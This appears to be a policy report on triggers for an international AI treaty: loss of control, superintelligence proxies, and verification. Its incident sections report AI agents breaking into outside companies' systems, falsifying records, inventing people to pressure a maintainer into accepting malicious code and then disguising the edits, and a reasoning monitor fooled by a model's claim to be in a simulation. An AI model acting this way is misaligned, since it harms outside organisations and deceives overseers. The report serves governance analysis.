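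Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, largely through its own AI-based defences, and locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI's alarm went off only on 19 July, after other agents in a separate test gained administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters. OpenAI discovered the earlier attack when it investigated that alarm, about a week after its agents had first reached another company's systems.

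OpenAI did not stop the attack either. Most of the agents stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face dealt with the rest. The episode is poor evidence about whether developers can halt a large group of agents when they need to, because OpenAI had not tried.

METR's account also has limits. The investigators worked from about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were "often unreliable". OpenAI set the period under review and could redact non-public information, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions unless the report notes otherwise. The investigation did not cover the later intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It also acknowledges that it weighed the risk that harsh treatment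 would discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws on this investigation and on both companies' disclosures. It ranks the incident among the clearest practical warnings so far of one way people could lose control of AI. Bengio said all three of his conditions had come together in a real system rather than in a laboratory. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it warns that the end of this episode does not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

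### Anthropic's tests and the British ones

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other developers to review their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports on 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, a model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. The six runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations. The two that Anthropic had managed to contact by publication had not noticed the break-ins.

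These models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner, not because they had forced their way out. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. It concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In its view, the models attacked real companies because they mistook them for part of the exercise.

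In September Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of that interpretation. It had found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. More importantly, it had tested its explanation by altering the evidence in the original transcripts and rerunning the models from points within them. Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, kept taking offensive actions even when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributed the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also regretted relying on what Claude said it believed. It found no sign that the models had coordinated, hidden their actions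 or pursued any goal beyond the assigned task.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, recorded similar incidents in its own laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. IST's commentary gives the total as 17, which matches the count for Mythos 5 alone. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

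The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended every run within about an hour. AISI stresses that no agent escaped from a sandbox. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to test the models' full capabilities.

AISI tested Mythos 5 in 43 runs, and the figures imply that it misbehaved in nine of them, about one in five. That is thousands of times the rate in Anthropic's first review, which covered many models and many kinds of test. So a threshold set as a rate of misbehaviour would mean very little unless the treaty also specified the test.

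### Which definitions would have fired

| | OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment failure that people stop | Yes, though most agents stopped for unknown reasons | Yes, if the intended isolation counts, though the runs mostly just ended | No, because the testers allowed internet access |
| System that resists being stopped | Unclear: agents falsified records, but OpenAI gave no order to stop | No | Unclear: an agent disguised its work, but the shutdown succeeded |
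| System that nobody can stop | No | No | No |
| Kind of system that no known method could control | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| UN panel's definition | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| IST's definition | No | No | No |

As the first row shows, a trigger for containment failures would have missed the British case, which IST considers the most worrying of those it reviewed in August because an agent set out to deceive real people. A better trigger for a treaty would be serious, unauthorised action by a system against outsiders, whatever its testers had allowed it to reach. That would cover the British case and Anthropic's incidents, but not the model that posted its results in the wrong place.

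The UN panel's definition is met because it joins its conditions with "or", so only one has to hold. As far as anyone knows, people could still switch these systems off, but OpenAI had failed to constrain its agents for several days, and hundreds of them had taken part in something no human had directed. None of the episodes was a loss of control under IST's stricter definition, since people could still contain the consequences.

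OpenAI agents had already escaped from a testing environment before July, which is one of Türk's tests for a "too powerful" AI. They made roughly 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, according to 80,000 Hours, and attacked the software service RubyGems about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. The public learned of both incidents only in September. If governments had promised to act on the first containment failure, they would have acted months late.

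The answer is least stable on IST's own scale. In August, the institute rated the OpenAI, Anthropic and British cases at Level 2. But its commentary says that Level 2 incidents must reach production *and* converge on the same indicator, while the February report required only one or the other. The ratings are also hard to reconcile with the criteria for higher levels. IST found two indicators in the OpenAI case, and two in one system are enough for Level 3. It found three in the British case, which is one of the signs of Level 4. After METR reported that the OpenAI agents had falsified records, one could argue that their case was also Level 4 because they had operated outside their intended limits and undermined a safety mechanism. A government that didn't want to act could reply that all of this happened during controlled evaluations, which is Level 1.

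The scale was designed to direct attention, and a rough scale can do that. But if it were the trigger for a binding commitment, each government could choose the level that suited it.

### Ordinary security lapses

Many people think "loss of control" is the wrong description. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the July intrusion was a failure of oversight by a company, and objects that the UN panel treated it mainly as a failure of model alignment. It adds that the panel presented corporate misbehaviour as a technical mystery, which drew attention away from an established remedy, corporate liability. Recorded Future, which sells security services, also calls the incident a governance failure and notes that the agents' techniques were largely familiar from human attacks.

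This view has strong support. IST found the same three enabling conditions in every case it reviewed: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a path to the internet. Anthropic believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Even the UN panel says the "default interpretation" is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, so it is closer to its critics than they suggest. Unlike them, it also has a graver worry, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

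One way to separate the two explanations is to keep the security the same and change the model. OpenAI reported that earlier models had met the same obstacle in its sandbox and given up. Anthropic built a simulated test whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. So the model matters, and more capable models do not always behave worse. But the newer models may have recognised that the test was a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to real systems.

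Better security may also become harder to rely on. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect stronger security controls alone to prevent a repeat. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitoring tools would have caught its incidents. The tools that block dangerous actions as they happen did well, but one that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. One of the investigators of the OpenAI incident, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called that incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

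For a treaty, the explanation matters mostly because it determines who has to respond. If the cause was one company's careless test environment, that company can fix it and its national regulator can fine it. If the cause lies in how developers train agents, other companies' models may have the same fault, and a response limited to OpenAI would leave them running. It was fairly clear within weeks who had broken into what, but the cause was harder to establish. Anthropic changed its explanation between July and September, even though it had its own models and transcripts and strong reasons to get the answer right. A trigger based on a system's actions could therefore have taken effect in July, whereas one based on their cause would have been delayed.

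## Signs of superintelligence as a trigger

Governments might prefer to act before anyone loses control of an AI system, by agreeing to respond when AI comes close to superintelligence. Superintelligence itself would make a poor trigger because there is no agreed test for it. The usual definition, AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, doesn't specify by how much or what "nearly all" covers. Examiners would also need questions that the best humans can't answer and a way to recognise a right answer. That is feasible in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but much harder for something like a thirty-year economic plan.

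Timing is a worse problem. Examiners can only test a system that exists, so a pass would come only after someone had built the system the treaty was supposed to prevent.

A treaty would therefore need a substitute that officials can measure and that tends to come before superintelligence. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, scores on capability indices, the length of task a model can finish, landmark scientific results, and the amount of AI research done by AI.

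### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The developer knows this number almost exactly, and outsiders can estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model trains on. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 8 × 10^23 operations.

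Developers have to plan for compute before training begins, so a compute limit, unlike the other candidate triggers, can apply before a dangerous system exists. This helps explain why compute appears in the EU's and California's rules and in the draft treaty against superintelligence.

The EU's figure of 10^25 operations is too low to serve as an alarm, though, because models passed it long ago. Outside analysts estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. That would mean a model had passed the figure a year before the EU adopted its AI Act. A much higher figure could raise the alarm too late, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation.

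Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the number of operations by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is how many times fewer operations current methods need than methods from a chosen base year to reach the same performance.

Suppose that efficiency triples every year. This is an assumption for illustration, but it is not far from published estimates. A fixed limit of 10^25 operations would then work out as follows:

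| Years after the base year | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute of a model trained at the limit | Operations needed to match the base-year model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 27 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 81 | 8.1 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^23 |

After four years, a developer can stay within the limit and build a model that would originally have taken about 80 times as many operations as the limit allows. A model that originally needed all the allowed operations can by then be trained far below the limit.

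Something like this has already happened. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Phi-4, from December 2024, scores 131 and the original GPT-4 scores 126, although Phi-4 took about one twenty-fifth as many operations to train. The comparison slightly favors Phi-4, because Microsoft trained it partly on text that other models had written, and the error ranges of the two scores overlap so much that the models may be equally capable. But GPT-4's training operations exceed the EU's figure, while Phi-4's are less than a tenth of it.

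A single change of method can have a similar effect within weeks. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training its existing V3 model to reason at length before answering. R1 scores 140 on Epoch AI's scale, seven points higher than V3. Before reasoning models appeared, the best models took about a year to gain six points.

Regulators could keep lowering the limit as efficiency improves, and EU law lets the European Commission amend its figure. In the example above, the limit would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. But regulators would need to know how fast efficiency was improving, and that rate differs between tasks and depends on methods that developers keep secret. If AI doubled the pace of improvement, efficiency would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. Each cut would also subject more developers to the limit, including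 smaller ones. A compute limit is therefore more useful for choosing which developers to inspect than for judging when superintelligence is near.

### Scores on capability indices

A capability index measures what a model can do, regardless of how the developer built it. Anyone with access to the model can run the tests, so outsiders don't have to rely on the developer's own results. However, they can usually test only released models.

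On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, beating the record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June, and at that rate the top score would have reached about 168 by November, so Fable 5.2 arrived roughly five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also put the score above trend, but they caution that it is "just one data point".

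No score on this scale marks superintelligence. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a score compares a model with other models, not with the best humans. Negotiators would therefore have to pick a threshold more or less arbitrarily. Scores can also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra's score as 166, and Epoch AI later listed it as 169. A trigger set at 168 would have been met because of that revision. Claude Fable 5's score has an error range of 159 to 166, so a treaty would also have to specify whether the middle or one of the ends counts.

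A single number also hides differences between skills. In Lee's breakdown, Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. If governments are worried about AI that builds better AI, the software score is probably more relevant, and it reverses the order of the two models.

The tests that make up an index also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. A much stronger model could hardly score higher on either. Some tests were never sound. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October and judged three to be flawed and one to be valid. The other four provided too little information for a verdict.

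High test scores do not guarantee competent work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, where human judges compare the AI's work with that of a paid professional. The best AI agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark began, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%, which still means failing on about five projects out of six. A trigger based on paid work would be much further from firing than one based on exams.

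### The length of task a model can finish

METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can finish. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. A model with a two-hour time horizon can complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

The time horizon is measured in hours, which diplomats can understand more easily than an index score. It has also followed a fairly steady trend, so it can be used to predict when a threshold will be met. In interviews from August and September 2025, one researcher at a frontier company assumed that the horizon would double every four months and that reaching 40 hours would take about five more doublings. That works out to about 20 months, or roughly spring 2027.

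A 50% success rate is far from reliable, however, and software tasks with clear instructions leave out much of what researchers do. Long tasks also take a lot of expert time to calibrate. If METR wanted fifty tasks that each take a month, and timed three people on each one, it would need 150 months of expert labour. Measurements therefore tend to become less precise as the models become more worrying. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. There is no agreed task length that would signal superintelligence, and it may become difficult to establish exactly when models pass even a modest mark such as 40 hours.

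### Landmark scientific results

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about which computational problems are hard, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. Scott Aaronson covers both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). OpenAI's AI also produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the subject of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems.

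Governments could trust a proof of an open mathematical problem more than most other signs of superintelligence. A developer can write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can then check every step, so nobody has to rely on the developer's account. An open problem also has no published solution for a model to memorise. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of the proof while the 1,147-page written version remained unreleased.

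If governments had made one of these proofs a trigger in 2024, it would have fired within the last three months. This would have shown that AI exceeds the best humans in parts of mathematics, a field that suits it unusually well because a system can make thousands of attempts at a proof and get a definite verdict on each. Most cognitive work offers nothing comparable. Public models from the same period performed much less impressively on Epoch AI's employee test.

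Landmark results can also reveal the capabilities of models that developers have not yet released. Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum computing conjecture from 2008 by its third day of work. But developers choose when to announce such results, and they would have a strong reason to withhold them if an announcement could halt their research.

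### AI that does AI research

Many researchers expect that superintelligence, if it comes, will come from AI systems that design better AI systems. This makes automated AI research an attractive trigger, because enforcement would respond to the process expected to produce superintelligence. Officials could measure how much of the research AI does, or how much this has sped up progress, but they would need information that only the developer has.

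AI's share of the work can rise a long way before progress speeds up. If a researcher spends half the week writing code, AI that made the coding instantaneous would let the researcher work at most twice as fast. Kwa applies similar reasoning to the amount of code a company produces, which also has a ceiling if other work is a strict bottleneck. A participant in the discussion of that analysis added that a team may test many more ideas with AI's help and still find good ones no more often than before.

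The remaining bottleneck may be judgement about which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this by giving Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, AI would have matched the best experts around midsummer 2026. Eight tasks are too few to settle whether AI can choose a whole research programme, but the result weakens the argument that only humans have the necessary judgement.

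Google DeepMind illustrates how hard it is to judge AI's effect on progress. In October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above trend, but the company credited that to more computing power and investment. On 29 November, The News International (2026) published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

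Both statements could be true. If advances become twice as hard to find and AI doubles the research effort, progress continues at the old pace even though half the effort comes from AI. A trigger based on the pace of progress would then miss a large change in who was doing the research. Or Kavukcuoglu may have been using "self-improvement" loosely. A treaty would need a definition clear enough that the company could not meet it in one month and deny doing so in another.

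### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic has already tried to set a numerical trigger for automated research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises two conditions in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its internal safety framework. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The second is that the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating the research, rather than from extra computing power or other inputs.

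METR investigated Anthropic's pace of model improvement from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. AP (2026) reported this central estimate, but METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

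The best-documented evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The statistical range was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that on public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. Only Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain.

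Another difficulty is choosing the baseline. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 points a year afterwards. Anyone who used the earlier rate as a baseline in 2025 would have found that the rate of progress had more than doubled, mostly because of a new training method. Anthropic's condition about causes is meant to exclude such cases, but it relies on a judgement about why progress sped up instead of a measurement.

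That judgement could decide whether the threshold is met. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8. That meets the threshold if AI only has to be the main cause of the doubling, but not if AI has to cause all of it.

Unsurprisingly, people have read the same number differently. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that still fell short of doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document called it plausible that the company had exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated that one of the document's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later Cotra,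 who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, judged that Anthropic had already crossed it.

In a treaty, a few hundredths could separate a legal training run from an illegal one, and a government under suspicion would presumably insist on the lowest defensible estimate. It might also reject evidence that it could not see. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Asking staff how much AI helps them would be a poor substitute. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging such effects. METR also objected that the report had overlooked the chance of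 a substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research, which a trigger that waited for full automation would also overlook.

Crossing an early threshold does not necessarily mean that disaster is close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. An early warning should come while the risk is still low, but it would justify closer inspection more easily than an immediate ban. Cotra's extrapolation is more worrying, since it suggests that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds.

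### What AI researchers think of such red lines

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026, gives the fullest account of researchers' opinions on this trigger. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profit organisations.

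Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they were split on red lines, and even supporters saw problems with putting them into practice.

One problem was how to specify a red line. A forecasting researcher argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the more "decoupled" it is from the danger behind it. Anthropic's factor of two partly supports this, since much of the argument is now about baselines and indices. A researcher at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare". Inspectors would also have to decide which kinds of self-improvement count, since even a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run) can help improve AI software. Some participants feared that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance.

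The remaining worry was that a red line could come too early and block useful work, or come too late to be of any use. One participant thought that any threshold set in 2025 would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might automate a good deal of research without much consequence. The 2026 record in mathematics gives that view some support, but the acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against it.

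Sceptics often preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research and more outside visibility into the models it uses internally. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep these models internal, a trigger based on tests of released models could fire months late or never.

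The sample was small and not random. Ten participants came through personal connections or recommendations, and the lead researcher alone developed the categories for analysing their answers. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured. They provided little evidence about China, though participants with some knowledge of its research community reported widespread doubt there about explosive growth in AI. If officials in Beijing share that doubt, they may see little reason to accept the trigger, or little harm in accepting it.

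Most published thresholds are still less specific than Anthropic's. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, from September 2026, found that the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks and similar documents remain largely qualitative or describe capabilities alone. The likelihood of harm can't be judged from capabilities alone, because it also depends on who uses the model and how well potential targets can defend themselves. The workshop report describes one proposal that would use a network of linked probabilities to estimate the chance that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses an agreed level of risk. A high enough estimate could then trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. The method needs well-calibrated estimates from experts, but there is little historical data to calibrate them on, and none for superintelligence.

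## Detecting that a line has been crossed

A trigger works only if someone outside the company learns that a system has met it. Governments can find out through verification, which means checking what developers are training and running whether or not anything has gone wrong, or through reports of incidents after they happen. A compute limit depends almost entirely on verification, because a forbidden training run can finish without an incident. A loss-of-control trigger depends mostly on incident reports, because inspectors can miss the event. When OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face in July, inspectors reading the company's power meters would presumably have seen an ordinary evaluation.

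### Four ways to cheat

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how one state could check another's large-scale AI work, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Developers would first declare, confidentially, which large clusters of chips they own and what they use them for. A cheat would then have four options:

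- lie about what a declared job was
- describe the job truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks a rule
- run an extra, undeclared job on a declared cluster
- build a cluster that nobody has declared

Inspectors have to guard against all four kinds of violation, because a sensible cheat picks the one least likely to be noticed. If they would catch 90% of the first three kinds but only 20% of hidden clusters, their real detection rate is 20%. In the earlier game between two rivals, that rate was enough to sustain an agreement only while each side trusted the other.

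### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four kinds of cheating.

| Layer | What inspectors would learn | What they could miss | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code, data and models each chip used | Activity on chips whose security a state has broken | Limited versions existed, probably hackable |
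| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips | Encrypted traffic, and links the tap cannot reach | Needed development |
| Analogue sensors, plus re-running of declared work | Power use, and whether declared results are reproducible | Undeclared work small enough to hide in the measurement error | Needed development |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Violations by a small, loyal team | Usable at short notice |
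| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Violations by people who lie well | Usable at short notice |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, hacked files, accounts from human sources | Whatever good counter-intelligence hides | An established practice |

In the first layer, chips would keep their own records. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software. That software could log the code and data behind each model and sign the log with a secret key, so that any tampering could be detected. Another feature, Confidential Computing, would let inspectors run an agreed test on a model and see only the result, not the model itself. The UK's AISI has piloted a version of this with Anthropic.

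Such features have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Engineers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million insecure chips, roughly what Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of this trouble, because engineers can design them purely for security and attach them to existing chips. Network taps, for example, would record traffic so that inspectors could compare it with what the declared job should produce. But manufacturers would have to redesign hardware beside the chips for the taps to reach every link.

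With analogue sensors, inspectors would re-run random segments of the declared training on computers that both sides trust, to see whether they get roughly the same results. They would also check whether the declared work accounts for all the power the cluster used. The weakness is measurement error. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a 5% error could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which is already large-scale by Baker and colleagues' definition.

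The other layers rely on large groups of people being hard to keep quiet. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. If 300 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will. With only 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. Automating AI research would therefore leave fewer potential witnesses as well as speeding up progress, although Baker and colleagues expect some to remain, such as the people who build and maintain data centres.

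Detection layers are more useful in combination. Three independent layers that each catch half of all violations would together catch seven out of eight. Evading one layer can also expose a violator to another. A state could put a data centre underwater to avoid satellites, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees might reveal the project.

Baker and colleagues concluded that states could probably get around the technical layers of verification until researchers made substantial progress on them. Governments have been slow to prepare. In August 2026, IFP, an American think tank, was still recommending that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

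### When the cheat is a government

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the violator is a state with plenty of money and technical skill. At $30,000 a chip, $3 billion buys 100,000 chips. The state wouldn't have to keep them in one place, because distributed training can split a training run across many sites. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each might do the work of one with 100,000, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small facilities.

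Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Few companies can make the chips, so inspectors could start at the factories. The low-tech method is to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave.

The high-tech method is to verify each chip's location by having it send signed replies to servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its request, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. But a state that extracted the chip's secret key could send the replies from another computer.

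A capable state could also disguise what its chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably recognise a training run from power readings if a government was trying to fool them. They prefer a method that makes large training runs impractical. Engineers would put chips in groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text of users' questions and the model's answers, but not the far larger updates that groups would have to exchange to train a model together.

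Most of their methods would need years of research, but they think states could verify many agreements fairly soon, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A government would have to let foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres, and its willingness to do so depends more on politics than on engineering.

Better algorithms also make cheating easier over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as in the earlier example, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. That is below the scale these checks are designed for. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit could hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

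### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention is the standard example of a ban without verification. It came into force in 1975 and prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it gives inspectors no right to enter laboratories. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, 2012). The programme employed tens of thousands of people.

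In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders could not settle the matter, and in the 1980s the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Meselson and colleagues later investigated in Sverdlovsk, and *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

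The outbreak was in effect an incident report that nobody could verify. The decisive evidence came from a person, which supports the use of whistleblowers, but it came 14 years after the treaty took effect. A programme with tens of thousands of employees kept its secret for that long, so assuming a 1% chance that any one person reports a violation is probably far too optimistic for a police state.

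Frontier AI training should be easier to inspect than biological weapons work, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The equipment for growing dangerous germs fits in an ordinary building and also makes vaccines. Once a state has trained a model, however, it can hide a copy more easily than a vial of anthrax.

### Who has to report an incident

The rules for reporting AI incidents are national or regional, and they cover different events.

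| Rule | Who reports to whom | What counts | The July intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, to the European Commission's AI Office | Serious harm to people, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Unclear from the text, but covered on the Commission's reading |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Mostly events that have already killed or injured someone | Not covered, according to state officials |
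| US federal guidance | Developers, voluntarily, to three federal agencies | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls; near misses | Would have been covered, but the guidance came out in October |

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the EU's definition of a serious incident for finished AI products and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. Of the harms the definition lists, only damage to property could plausibly fit the July intrusion, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines fill the gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts.

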